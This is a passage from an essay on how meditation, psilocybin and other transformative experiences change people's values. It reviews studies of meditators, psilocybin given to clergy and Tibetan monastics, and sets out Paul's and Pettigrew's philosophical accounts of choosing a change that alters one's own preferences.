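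Earlier mental illness doesn't obviously explain these ideas, because 10 of the 33 had a psychiatric history, compared with 10 of the other 35. But the comparison may miss some people in whom meditation revived an old illness, because the original study excluded anyone whose psychological experiences before meditating closely resembled the later ones.

One young man had enjoyed three ten-day retreats and went to a fourth, at 23, with more determination. Around the eighth day he began to have visions in which he had to sacrifice himself to save mankind. When a recorded talk mentioned a tree, he took it as an instruction to sit under one and suffer as the Buddha had. His terrified parents later found him doing this at home. He received no diagnosis or medication, and the ideas faded over six months. Another practitioner threw water in a teacher's face, believing the teacher was part of a plot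 to harm the world.

Neither of them necessarily acquired a new terminal value. Many people want to save the world, and these two had come to hold false beliefs about how to do it. Like Maya, who threw away her insecticide after watching ants, they acted differently because they believed something new. But Maya could have checked her belief against research before acting on it, whereas the young man said he had lost the ability to recognise his visions as mental images. His earlier self would surely have objected, even if his wish to help people had never changed.

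A 51-year-old man kept more of his judgement. For years he had felt an "energy" moving his body, and had come to treat it as a guide. One day he felt it lift him out of the bath and walk him to a second-floor balcony, where his leg began to rise towards the edge. He thought the energy wanted to fly and didn't know he couldn't, so he pulled back. He still follows it, but more cautiously, and has become a spiritual teacher. He says it has anchored him in loving-kindness.

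### People who found the change meaningful

The Varieties study recruited people who had had trouble. Wood, Kock and colleagues (2026), in *Intense Meditation-Related Experiences (IMREs) and Perceived Impacts on Self and Worldview*, instead looked for meditators whose experience had been intense and had become central to their identity. They interviewed 13 and gave them pseudonyms. All 13 said that they and their worldview had changed. This isn't surprising, since people could take part only if they scored highly on a questionnaire about how much the experience had shaped them.

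The interviews are more useful for showing how the same kind of experience can come to mean something different to a person. When Diego's sense of self first vanished, it was the most terrifying moment of his life. Later, while hugging his wife, he felt so much love that he was willing to give up his identity for it. The next time his sense of self disappeared, he was at peace, and he said he would now live with this new "core identity". Between the first time and the last, it was mainly his beliefs about losing himself that had changed.

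Some people drew contradictory beliefs from their experiences. Dorothy became convinced that her father's soul had survived his death, while Alexander decided that people have no souls. They can't both be right, so feeling certain of a belief after an intense experience is poor evidence that it is true.

Some participants described better conduct as well as new beliefs. Nani, who used to think meditation was for "hippies", said that it made her more patient with her children, but Wood and colleagues didn't check this with the children. Several participants had avoided telling other people about their experiences, often because they were afraid of seeming crazy. Lawson, who had an atheist upbringing, didn't think he would talk to his family about his sense of the divine, so the people best placed to notice a change in his values didn't know to look for one. Most participants were still committed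 to meditation, so the study also misses many of those who gave it up after a bad experience.

In a much larger set of interviews, people said that such a change had become permanent, and they generally welcomed it. Martin (2020), in *Clusters of individuals experiences form a continuum of persistent non-symbolic experiences*, interviewed 319 adults for 6 to 12 hours each. Martin uses "persistent non-symbolic experience" to mean lasting forms of what others call enlightenment, mystical experience or nondual awareness, in which the division between oneself and the world seems to disappear. He found consistent changes in the sense of self, thinking, emotion, perception and memory. The accounts fell into groups, which he arranged along a continuum.

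These interviews help balance a study that looked for problems, but they have the opposite bias. People who believe they are enlightened have reason to describe their new lives favourably, and those whose change wore off or ended in hospital would be unlikely to volunteer for a study of persistent enlightenment. Martin also met the participants after they had changed, so a participant who says she used to be anxious is relying on her memory, which is one of the five things that had supposedly changed. Values and motives are not among those five. Even if every account is accurate, a person could feel less like a separate self and still want most of what she wanted before.

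### Progress or illness

Two people who undergo the same change may hear opposite judgments of it, depending on whom they ask. In *Progress or Pathology?*, Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues (2020) went back to the Varieties interviews and identified 11 criteria that practitioners and teachers had used to interpret a difficult experience or decide whether someone needed help. These included how distressing the experience was, how long it lasted, whether the person could control it, still function, or doubt what they were experiencing, and whether the teacher felt able to deal with it.

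The teachers often disagreed about how to apply these criteria. One Zen practitioner's teacher told her that her hallucinations were "very encouraging", but that she should let them go. A Theravāda teacher considered any vision or hallucination a serious warning sign. Some teachers regarded terror as an inevitable stage on the path, but another told a woman that the change in her sense of self couldn't have been enlightenment because she was suffering too much. One teacher in a monastery said that each difficult stage shouldn't last more than a day, while another teacher thought that the stages together might last for years.

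Psychiatrists' own criteria depend partly on whether a person can control the experience. The American manual of mental disorders says that clinicians should not diagnose depersonalisation, a feeling of being detached from oneself, when people bring it on voluntarily through meditation. It adds that some people start this way and then lose control. A meditator who can't make the feeling stop could therefore have a disorder when another who feels exactly the same does not.

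Some practitioners didn't fully accept the explanations others gave them for their experiences. Of the 33 with delusion-like ideas, 15 had received psychiatric care or a diagnosis but still thought their experience was at least partly religious. Seven regarded theirs as psychiatric, and the other 11 either rejected psychiatric explanations or never considered them.

Misjudging a meditator's distress can do serious harm. A woman of 32 became frightened and paranoid on a ten-day Tibetan Buddhist retreat. She asked the main teacher whether she was going crazy, and he told her to keep meditating for the benefit of all people. A second teacher said that progress should make her happy, not afraid. Her boyfriend suggested that she stop, but she didn't. After the retreat she began to think that her friends were trying to hurt her, and three days later she was in hospital. Three weeks after that,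 she felt a "special need inside" to start again, and within about three days of resuming she was psychotic. The experience may itself make a meditator want to go on, even though she can in principle stop whenever she likes.

Teachers also have an interest in how these changes are judged. Lindahl and colleagues point out that teachers who wait to see how things turn out can credit good outcomes to the practice and blame bad ones on the student's past. One practitioner's teachers suggested that she must have had some earlier trauma, but she couldn't think of any. She said of her difficulties with meditation, "This was the most traumatic thing that happened in my life!"

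Many teachers put less effort into deciding what an experience was than into deciding whether the student needed help. That makes sense in an emergency, because a suicidal student needs help whatever the cause. But it doesn't show whether a calm, healthy student who has lost interest in his career is better off.

### By whose values?

Lindahl and colleagues argue that anyone assessing a meditator should start from that person's own values and goals, even if the teacher or the tradition sees things differently. That seems right, but those values may have changed. Suppose a man takes up meditation to sleep better, and two years later he sleeps well but no longer cares about his work as an architect. Judged by the values he started with, he has gained something he wanted but lost something he wanted to keep, though it isn't a loss by his present values.

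The architect's earlier values are the better standard, though not a final one, because people tend to approve of whatever they have come to care about. If he has realised that he only became an architect to please his mother, his earlier self might have accepted that as a good reason to stop. But his earlier self would not have accepted "I don't mind any more" as a reason. The same loss of interest would be a success for a monk who entered a monastery to give up ambition. A teacher who has spent his life among monks may rightly see it as a success for the monk but mistakenly assume the same is true for the architect.

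Starting from the meditator's values works badly when someone is manic or deluded, because he may be unable to tell whether what is happening serves those values. Lindahl and colleagues therefore suggest also considering his relationships inside and outside the meditation community. People outside it who knew him before he began meditating may be especially helpful, because they can say what he used to care about and are less likely to have adopted the same new ideas.

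People can agree in advance to a change only if they know it might happen. Buddhist writers have described some of the dangers for centuries. The *Śūraṅgama Sūtra*, a text at least 1,200 years old, lists fifty deceptive states that can arise in meditation and warns of practitioners who wrongly believe they have become saints. Many Westerners learn to meditate from more cheerful sources. Lindahl and Britton mention a popular book, *No Self, No Problem*, and found similar ideas in mindfulness courses for stress and depression. Participants learn to replace "I am angry" with "anger is present", and one course book says that thoughts are not really "mine" or "me".

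Someone who enrols to worry less is therefore practising, in a mild form, one of the six changes in the sense of self. For most people the change probably goes no further. But a quarter of the practitioners in the Varieties study were meditating an hour a day or less when their difficulties began, so the risk isn't confined to long retreats. Lindahl and colleagues don't report how many of them had heard beforehand that anything like this could happen.

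Baer and colleagues point out that doctors have to explain a drug's risks before they prescribe it, and meditation teachers could do the same. They would need to mention more than anxiety and bad dreams, because a person deciding whether to meditate intensively would also want to know that she might stop caring about some things she cares about now, and that she might not mind the change.

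## Clergy given psilocybin and monks taught that there is no self

A minister or a monk has publicly committed to a set of values, and his work and daily routine follow from them. If those values change, other people may notice, because he may stop preaching or praying. But he also has strong reasons to keep professing his creed whatever he feels, so what he professes may be weak evidence of his motives.

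### Psilocybin for priests and rabbis

In October 2015, Hunt Priest, an Episcopal minister near Seattle, saw a magazine advertisement seeking clergy for a study of psilocybin and "sacred experience". According to Pollan's *This is Your Priest on Drugs*, he applied because he was burned out and felt his work had become mostly administration.

*Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy* (Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of that study, which took place at Johns Hopkins and New York University. None of the 29 participants had taken a psychedelic before. The researchers randomly assigned 13 of them to start at once and 16 to wait about six months. Participants took 20 mg of psilocybin per 70 kg of body weight in the first session and 20 or 30 mg per 70 kg in the second, about a month later.

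Six months after screening, the group that had taken psilocybin reported greater improvements in their religious practices, their attitudes to their religion and their effectiveness as religious leaders than the group that had not. Sixteen months after the second session, 96% of the 24 people who completed both sessions ranked one of them among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives, and 79% strongly agreed that the sessions had improved their religious practices and their daily sense of the sacred.

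The six-month comparison is weaker than it sounds. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah, the main questionnaire asked participants to look back and rate changes over the previous five months. Participants knew whether they had taken psilocybin, and those still waiting for their promised dose had little reason to report a transformation. The later follow-ups had no comparison group because the delayed group had taken the drug by then.

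Those follow-ups also leave out the five people who didn't return for a second session. One was Rita Powell, now the Episcopal chaplain at Harvard. Pollan reports that her first session brought her face to face with "the abyss". She told a panel at Harvard that one of her guides kept trying to reassure her that psilocybin experiences were good and beautiful. If none of the five would have ranked a session among their most spiritually significant experiences, the figure would drop from 96% to 79%.

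### What the clergy did next

Five of the 24 have since turned their careers towards psychedelics, according to *Researchers gave psychedelic drugs to clergy across religions* (Post, 2025). Jaime Clark-Soles, a Baptist seminary professor, now studies psychedelics and Christianity, and Dave Barnhart, a Methodist pastor, trained in psychotherapy with ketamine. The other three founded organisations for people of their own faith who are interested in psychedelics. Priest founded his for Christians, Rabbi Zac Kamenetz for Jews and Sughra Ahmed for Muslims.

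This is clearer evidence of changed conduct than most psilocybin studies offer, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's terminal values changed. Priest told Lattin, in *Pioneering Clergy of Diverse Religions Embrace Psychedelics*, that his experience felt like "a second ordination". He had wanted to bring people closer to God before he took the drug, and he may just have come to believe that psychedelics would do this better than a parish could.

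Priest's organisation received $25,000 from the family foundation of T. Cody Swift, a philanthropist who part-funded the study and interviewed its participants. Swift also helps to fund Kamenetz's group. Priest gave up a parish, which suggests he was sincere, but the funding, as well as the drug, helped make his new career possible.

None of the participants in these accounts describes leaving their religion. By contrast, *Navigating groundlessness*, a set of interviews about distress after psychedelic experiences, includes someone who had thought about becoming a rabbi and became a pagan instead. The clergy may have kept their faith because they had already built their lives around it.

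Within their religions, though, they moved in different directions, and two priests did so without needing to change their creeds. An Eastern Orthodox priest whom Pollan calls Father Gregory had hated the liturgy and performed it mechanically. After psilocybin he found it meaningful, and said of his earlier life, "I don't think I really believed in what I had been doing." Roger Joslin, an Episcopal priest, had long accepted that all creation is one, but now he felt it, he said, "in my bones".

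James Lindberg, a Lutheran pastor, had what Lattin describes as a crisis of faith. *A minister, a rabbi and the man who gave them psilocybin* (Gunther, 2020) reports that he questioned his place in the church and then recommitted himself to it. He now spends less time teaching people what their faith should be and more time listening to them. Ahmed drifted away from prayers and rituals and felt unmoored for years, but she told Pollan that she felt closer to God than ever. Her earlier self might have welcomed that closeness but objected to how she reached it.

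Lucid News' *New Clergy Study Echoes Roland Griffith's Early Research* describes two participants who found it hard to go back to preaching the same doctrines and felt isolated because they couldn't tell their congregations what had happened. A parishioner who heard only their sermons might not have noticed any change.

The trial relied on what participants reported about themselves, but clergy leave unusually good records of their work, so researchers could have checked some of these claims. They could have removed the dates from sermons given before and after the sessions and asked readers to sort them. Several participants told Pollan that attendance had risen, which a church could check by counting.

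### Objections to the clergy study, and the replies

The volunteers were not typical. Pollan reports that 97% were white, 76% Christian and 69% male. The researchers struggled to recruit Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus. Plenty of rabbis were willing, but most had already tried a psychedelic. Rick Strassman, a psychiatrist who has also studied psychedelics, told Pollan that volunteers were likely to be hungry for a mystical experience, and that he wouldn't expect a stodgy Talmudic scholar to apply.

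The setting encouraged the clergy to have a sacred experience. Priest took his capsule from an incense burner shaped like a chalice, and remembers the psychologist William Richards telling him, in effect, that he was about to meet God. His memory isn't entirely reliable, since a university review of the video contradicted his claim that a guide had touched his head. But the advertisement and the later questionnaires used the language of sacred experience. The published paper acknowledges that this could have biased the answers, according to Religion News Service's *After a decade of controversy, clergy psychedelic study is published*.

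Expectation can't explain everything that happened. Kamenetz looked forward to more beauty and gratitude in his second session but felt that he had fallen into a dark hole. Powell's abyss wasn't what her guides had led her to expect either.

The conduct of the study raised more serious concerns. After an audit, a Johns Hopkins review board required the researchers to disclose that two people it had not approved, one of them a funder, had worked directly on the study. The board had approved the team member who led the analysis of the interviews, but had not known that this person was also a funder. Pollan presumes that this person was Swift. The successor to a charity dedicated to making "direct experience of the sacred more available to more people" also funded the study, and its adviser, Robert Jesse, helped design the study and write the paper.

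Reason's *The Most Controversial Paper in the History of Psychedelic Research* reports that study co-author Matthew Johnson accused Griffiths of running the laboratory like a new-age retreat and using it to promote psychedelics. Griffiths, who died in 2023, had told Lattin that he had no theological or political agenda. Stephen Ross, who led the New York part of the study, conceded to Pollan that a donor shouldn't conduct research. Swift said that he hadn't known his dual role had gone unreported and that he had always planned to disclose it in the paper. Fifteen participants signed an open letter disagreeing with a pastor who had called the study part of a strategy to bring psychedelics into mainstream religion.

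These replies make deliberate deception less likely, but they don't remove the bias. A funder with a stake in the answers analysed the interviews, which contain the best evidence about creed and vocation, so the bias matters most there. The other accounts come mainly from journalists' conversations with participants willing to go public. Pollan himself has argued for the potential of psychedelics and gave money to a professorship that Griffiths regarded as part of his legacy.

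Johnson told Reason that religious professionals willing to join a psychedelic study "tend to respond like others", and this reading of the results seems about right.

### Monastics who deny the self and fear losing it

Buddhism teaches that no self persists from one moment to the next, and Buddhist philosophers argue that people fear death because they wrongly believe that one does. Parfit also thought that giving up this belief should make death less troubling and change how people regard others. If so, monks and nuns who have studied the doctrine should be less afraid of death and more generous than other people.

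In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this prediction by surveying Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus around Varanasi, and Americans. They also asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist ought to.

To measure belief in a continuing self, researchers asked 520 people, including 60 monastics, to rate how connected they would be to the person they expected to be in a week, a year and five years, from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). Participants also rated their belief that they had an unchanging core self from 1 to 7. On a checklist, they then indicated whether they reassured themselves about death with the thought that no self lasts anyway.

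A larger group of 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, completed a 31-item scale on what frightened them about the prospect of dying within a year. Four items concerned the destruction of the self.

Finally, 1,181 people, including 240 monastics, imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a single dose of medicine and live six months longer, or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, with the stranger's added time rising from a month or less to more than five years.

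| Group | Connected to future self (0–100) | Core self (1–7) | Uses no-self to cope with death | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Always keeps the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6 | 1.7 | 95% | 5.7 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49 | 3.1 | 45% | 3.0 | not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52 | 3.0 | 75% | 3.6 | not asked |
| Hindus | 57 | 5.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 34% |
| American Christians | 79 | 5.5 | 0% | 3.1 | 26% |
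| Nonreligious Americans | 79 | 5.5 | 9% | 3.3 | 31% |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | not asked | 1.5 | 90% | 2.2 | not asked |

The first two columns give the average for all the Americans together, since religion made no difference to their answers.

The monastics denied the self almost exactly as the scholars said they should, but they were far more afraid of losing it than any other group, even though their doctrine is supposed to cure that fear. Their average over all 31 items was similar to that of most other groups, so they weren't more afraid of death in general. Nearly three-quarters would keep six months of life for themselves even if a stranger could have had more than five years.

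### Why the doctrine might not have helped

Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics still feel like lasting selves, whatever they believe. Remembering your first kiss makes it seem that the kiss happened to you, and arguments against the self may not change that. But the doctrine may persuade people that they won't continue into another life. A monastic would then expect death to end the only self he feels he has, while Christians and Hindus expect an immortal soul to survive. Marginal Revolution's *Do Tibetan Buddhists fear death the most?* (2018) compares the result to an income effect in economics. On that reading, a person who thinks he has less life is less willing to give some of it to others.

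This explanation is ingenious but goes well beyond the data. The monastics believed in life after death at least as much as the other groups did. This doesn't refute the explanation, because a person can believe in rebirth without believing that he will be the one reborn, but the survey apparently didn't ask about that difference. It would help to know whether the monastics who were most certain that they wouldn't continue after death were also the most afraid of it.

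Another possibility is that people who fear death are drawn to monasteries. Nichols and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't measure the monastics before they entered. But people with a general fear of death should have scored higher on the whole scale, and these monastics didn't, so selection could explain the result only if monasteries attract people who fear the loss of the self in particular.

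None of the monastics were long-term meditators, which better explains part of the result. Buddhist philosophers distinguish between a belief in a self that people learn from doctrines, which argument can remove, and an innate sense of self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. If they are right, studying the no-self doctrine without meditating should leave the fear unchanged. This doesn't explain why the monastics were more afraid than people who had never studied the doctrine.

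The monastics may also have understood the questions differently. One item says that dying frightens the respondent "because of the loss and destruction of the self". Monastics are taught that attachment to a self makes people fear death, so a monastic might agree with the item because he thinks it correctly explains his fear, even if the fear is mild. The scholars disagreed with the item, but they were describing someone who had overcome this attachment.

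The monastics may also have misread the fear scale. On the form, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 meant "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the numbers afterwards. If the monastics read the scale the wrong way round, their true average would be 8 − 5.74, or 2.26, almost identical to the scholars' 2.23. The match may well be a coincidence. Lay Tibetans answered in the same language and didn't produce a similar result, and a misread scale wouldn't explain what the monastics did with the medicine.

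The medicine was imaginary, and the monastics' choices about it have other possible explanations. Nichols and colleagues mention that the monastics may have been more honest than other people, or may have thought they could do more good with six months than a random stranger could. The researchers didn't give lay Tibetans this task, so they couldn't separate the effect of monastic life from that of Tibetan culture.

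The survey is therefore good evidence that accepting the doctrine of no-self doesn't reliably make people less afraid or less selfish, but much weaker evidence that accepting it makes them more afraid or more selfish.

### When creed and motive come apart

Father Gregory and the monastics appear to be opposite cases. His feelings about his creed changed while the creed stayed the same, whereas the monastics had adopted a creed that their feelings didn't match. Only his case includes a reported change, because the monastics were surveyed once and nobody knows how afraid they were before. Still, both cases suggest that what a person professes and what moves him can differ for years, and that one can change without the other.

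The gap may be narrower than it looks, because the fear ratings and the answers about imaginary medicine are also self-reports. But the doctrine supplies a ready answer to whether there is a lasting self. It's harder to recite an answer about how many months a stranger would have to gain, so that kind of question probably reveals more about motives.

The monastics' answers about the future seem to reflect Buddhist doctrine about persons rather than what they expected for themselves. For the question about connectedness, participants were told to consider their personality, values, ambitions and life goals. Every monastic gave zero for five years ahead, which taken literally means that none of them expected to keep a single value or goal. Yet most presumably expected to go on being Buddhists.

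A researcher who relied on such answers would conclude that the monastics' values would soon disappear. The same researcher might have found Father Gregory's values stable if he had affirmed the Church's teachings both before and after psilocybin. It would be more useful to ask people about choices that their creed doesn't settle, and better still to observe them making choices that require a sacrifice. Barnhart told Religion News Service that profound spiritual experiences don't automatically make people more ethical, and the clergy study didn't require participants to show that they had become so.

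Even with a perfect record of someone's choices, we couldn't tell which of them express his values. Suppose a monk who would keep the medicine goes on a long meditation retreat, and afterwards would give it to the stranger. He now ranks the outcomes differently, so by the definition of value preservation his values have changed. His earlier self would be delighted if he had sincerely wanted to care less about himself, but might be appalled to learn that he had given away six months of his life if he had only been repeating what his teachers said. To find out whether he had wanted the change, someone would have to ask him before the retreat whether he wanted to become someone who would give the medicine away, and make it easy for him to say no.

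## Paul's vampire and the patient's consent: choosing a change that alters preferences

Asking a monk beforehand whether he wants to become more generous is useful only if he knows what he would be agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some changes nobody can know this beforehand, because only going through the change gives people the knowledge and preferences they need to judge it. If Paul is right, careful planning won't reliably protect the values of people who alter their own minds, and a patient can't fully consent to a drug that may change what he cares about.

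### The offer

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of a 2014 book on transformative experience, Paul imagines that one painless bite could permanently turn you into a vampire. You would gain immortal strength and new senses, and you would look fantastic in everything you wore, but you would have to drink blood and avoid sunlight. All your friends have done it, and they love it.

The usual way to make a big decision is to imagine each outcome, judge how good it would be, and weigh it by how likely it is. Suppose a woman thinks an operation has an 80% chance of giving her a life she would rate 9 out of 10 and a 20% chance of one she would rate 2. The expected value is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, so if she rates her present life at 6, she should have the operation.

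Paul thinks this method fails for the vampire because you don't know what to put in place of the 9 and the 2. Nothing in human life is enough like being a vampire to let you imagine it. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it. Such experiences are common and often trivial. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time. But becoming a vampire would also be personally transformative, because it would change what you want. A vegetarian who now finds blood disgusting would come to crave it. Her new life would be horrible by her present preferences but might be wonderful by her later ones.

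The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Transformative Experience* calls the first difficulty "the argument from radical ignorance", and quotes Paul's view that changing preferences make the problem "doubly serious". Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, she argues that it isn't rational to choose either to become a parent or to remain childless because of what you imagine parenthood would be like. The argument therefore doesn't favour caution, since someone who turns down a change may know as little about it as someone who accepts it.

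In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) identifies three assumptions behind Paul's argument. The first is that people have real degrees of preference and should consult them when they deliberate. The second is that how a life feels from the inside matters to the decision. The third is that you have to imagine that feeling yourself to find out how much it is worth to you.

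The second assumption limits how far Paul's argument applies to value preservation. Gandhi can refuse the murder pill without knowing what it is like to enjoy killing people, because he objects to what would happen to the victims. Likewise, Anna can refuse the pill that would make her content without her father's happiness, even if she can't imagine that contentment. Both need to predict what they would do afterwards, and an observer could help them with that. The argument is a bigger problem for people who care mainly about how their own lives will feel, or who can't predict how their conduct will change.

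### What other people's experience can teach

Your vampire friends can at least give you evidence about how good it is to be a vampire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in which everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience but can't say what it was like. Looking in the box would be reasonable. If you can learn from testimony how good an experience is without learning what it is like, you may have the value you need to make the decision.

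Paul replies that such a choice isn't authentic, because in a decision about how to live, you should put your own value on the outcome. If a woman doesn't want a child but has one because parents report being happier in surveys, she has let experts decide for her. Many people seem to share this concern. In one experiment, Oktar and Lombrozo asked people to choose between a partner who was a better match on paper and one who felt right. Participants leaned towards the second, even though the method behind the first was accurate. But Paul's objection is about who makes the decision, and a decision you make yourself can still turn out badly.

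A better reason to distrust the vampires is that the bite, unlike looking into the box, changes what people count as a good experience. The vampires judge their lives by vampire standards, so they would probably be just as enthusiastic if the bite had destroyed everything they used to care about. It would be more useful to ask about their behavior now, such as whether they still visit their parents and how many people they have bitten.

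Paul allows an exception when science can predict very accurately how good or bad an outcome will be for someone. That person can then rely on the prediction instead of imagining the outcome, which Paul calls "reflective replacement". For example, nobody needs to try heroin to refuse it. The exception is a large concession because it makes the dispute partly about how accurate the predictions are.

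The philosopher Sarah Moss explains why averages may not be accurate enough for an individual. Suppose that half of all women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who is unsure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. People considering a transformative experience may not even know which of their characteristics affect the outcome. The healthy volunteers in psilocybin trials were often spiritual seekers, so a sceptic can't assume that their results apply to her.

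Other philosophers think that we can learn a lot from similar experiences. Harman suggests that looking after a much younger sibling gives someone an idea of what being a parent is like, and Krishnamurthy suggests babysitting or raising a cat. Sharadin points out that parents are often tired and short of money, and that many people already know how that feels. Paul answers that if Harman's experience was close enough, becoming a parent would not have been transformative for her, because the earlier experience would already have transformed her.

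This answer protects the argument by narrowing it. Whether a choice is transformative depends on the chooser's history, and she may not find out whether babysitting was similar enough to parenthood until her baby arrives. People can also face one kind of transformation without the other. An experienced psychedelic user has a good idea of what a trip is like, but the next one could still change her values.

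Kind argues that imagination comes in degrees. People with enough of it could start from an evening's babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood, perhaps with the help of novels. Arpaly blames "crappy" imaginations for most of our ignorance. For example, people tend not to realise that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, though they could have worked this out. These replies are convincing about parenthood but much less so about gaining a new sense. Losing the feeling of being a separate self may be closer to gaining a sense, though a meditator who has briefly experienced that loss on retreat has something to start from.

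### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is to ask whether you want to discover what life as a vampire would be like and who you would become, rather than whether that life would be better. If you do want to discover this, you can rationally accept the bite, because it will satisfy a preference you already have.

According to Villiger, few philosophers have accepted this proposal. One objection is that if the unknown quality of vampire life could outweigh everything you know about it, it could also outweigh the value of finding out. Another is that the proposal doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as joining the army and entering a monastery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that curiosity seems a poor reason to have a child, who has interests of their own.

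Wanting to discover who you will become also does little to protect your values, because that wish is satisfied equally well whether you become kind or cruel. Someone who takes psilocybin purely out of curiosity has approved the experiment in advance, but she has not necessarily approved its result.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had described much of the problem in a 2006 paper on "big decisions", her term for irrevocable decisions that change a person's core beliefs and desires. She thought people couldn't make them rationally, in the sense of choosing the best option by a fixed standard, because the decision changes the standard. But she thought people could still be reasonable about them, by making the break with their old lives less abrupt and leaving themselves a way back. For example, a couple considering marriage might live together first.

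The same advice would suggest a weekend retreat before a three-month one. But small steps can weaken the values that would have made a person stop, as Gandhi's series of pills did, so she would do well to set her limits before the first retreat.

### Averaging the values of present and later selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) offers a decision method for people who know roughly how their values will change. He became interested in the problem while deciding, over more than a decade, whether to adopt a child. He valued time with friends and thought fatherhood would leave him less of it, but he had seen other new parents come to value time with their children more.

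His solution treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values, and averages them. For each option a, the formula is:

V(a) = Σₛ Pₐ(s) × Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(a)

Here s is one way things might turn out, including how the person's values develop. Pₐ(s) is how likely the person now thinks s is if they choose a. Uₛ,ᵢ(a) is how highly the self at time i would rate that outcome, and αₛ,ᵢ is the weight that self receives, with the weights adding up to 1. Only the present self's beliefs count, because all the selves want their beliefs to be true, and the present self can already take the evidence into account. Values have no such shared aim, so Pettigrew thinks later selves could reasonably complain if the present self ignored what they wanted.

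Suppose Irene, a surgeon, is thinking of becoming a nun. She rates convent life at 2 and her present life at 7. She is sure that she would come to rate convent life at 9 if she entered the convent, and that she would still rate her present life at 7 if she stayed a surgeon.

| | Irene's rating now | Irene's rating later |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the convent | 2 | 9 |
| Remain a surgeon | 7 | 7 |

Suppose Irene ignores her past self and gives weight w to her present self and 1 − w to her later self. The convent then scores 2w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 7w, while surgery scores 7 whatever the weights. She should therefore enter the convent only if w is less than 2/7, or about 29%. If she weights both selves equally, the convent scores 5.5 and she should stay where she is.

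Pettigrew's own example has the same form but gives a different result. Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer, which she rates at 5, and a police officer, which she rates at 3. She values having some control over her work, and the police would give her little. But she expects that joining the police would make her value conformity more and rate the job at 10. If w is the weight she gives her present self's rating, she should join if 3w + 10(1 − w) is more than 5. This holds whenever w is less than 5/7, so she can give her present self most of the weight and still choose the change.

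Irene may not be sure that the convent will change her. Suppose she will still rate that life at 2 if it doesn't. If c is the chance that it does, the convent scores 2 + 7c(1 − w). Even if she gives her present self a weight of only 10%, she has to be at least 79% confident that she will come to love being a nun.

Someone who gives the present self all the weight reasons like the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model, which judges everything by its current goals. Someone who gives all the weight to the later self reasons like the hedonistic agent, which adopts whatever goals are easiest to satisfy. In the earlier example, taking the contentment pill was worth 1.5 to Anna by her present values and 10 by those she would have afterwards, while refusing it was worth 6 either way. If we treat her later selves as one, she should take the pill if her present self has a weight below 0.47,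 which is only slightly less than an equal share.

That seems wrong, because a person shouldn't be able to override her present values by creating a later self who is pleased with everything. Pettigrew describes a case with the same difficulty. Deborah wants a baby, but she has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't swap it for any other. She should obviously wait, even though her later self would be glad she hadn't.

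### What settles the weights?

Pettigrew says the weights should add up to 1, but rationality otherwise leaves them largely open. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he explains that we owe something to our future selves because our decisions affect them, and may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for us, but that this "leaves a lot of wiggle room". Irene's younger self, who gave up her twenties to train as a surgeon, might have a claim to some of the weight. If that self would also rate the convent at 2 and surgery at 7, the convent wins only if her past and present selves together get less than 2/7 of the weight.

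Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this freedom limits the theory's practical use. She takes an example from the book in which Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but expects that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves who resemble the present one, so Fernando should sign. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but expects to prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should commit herself to the portraits, although her later values seem morally better.

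Burri accepts that Pettigrew's theory could include a rule giving better values more weight, but the person would still have to decide for herself which values are better. Giving more weight to similar selves also makes the theory less likely to recommend large changes. The more the convent would change Irene, the less weight the resulting nun's preferences would get, and they already need more than 5/7 of the weight for the theory to favor the convent. This weighting would protect Anna from the pill, but it would also make it hard for a cruel person to justify becoming kind.

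Another problem is how to compare the two selves' numbers. Pettigrew measures how much someone values an outcome by offering them gambles. If 0 is the worst outcome for Irene and 10 the best, her 7 for surgery means she would be equally happy with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst. This works for one self at one time, but the worst and best outcomes may be different for the nun. If her 9 corresponded to only a 6 on the surgeon's scale, the convent could never be the better choice, whatever the weights. Pettigrew thinks both selves can be put on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the success of all such comparisons an open question.

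In a 2022 response to Pettigrew, Paul also objects to making these comparisons, citing research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare. The research suggests that it is hard to compare the ratings of selves who have lived differently. Paul's other objection is that the method treats a future self like a stranger whose interests one has to consider, when the person choosing is going to be that self. Averaging does leave this out, though people who can't imagine being their future selves may have no better option than to treat those selves as fairly as they would treat a stranger.

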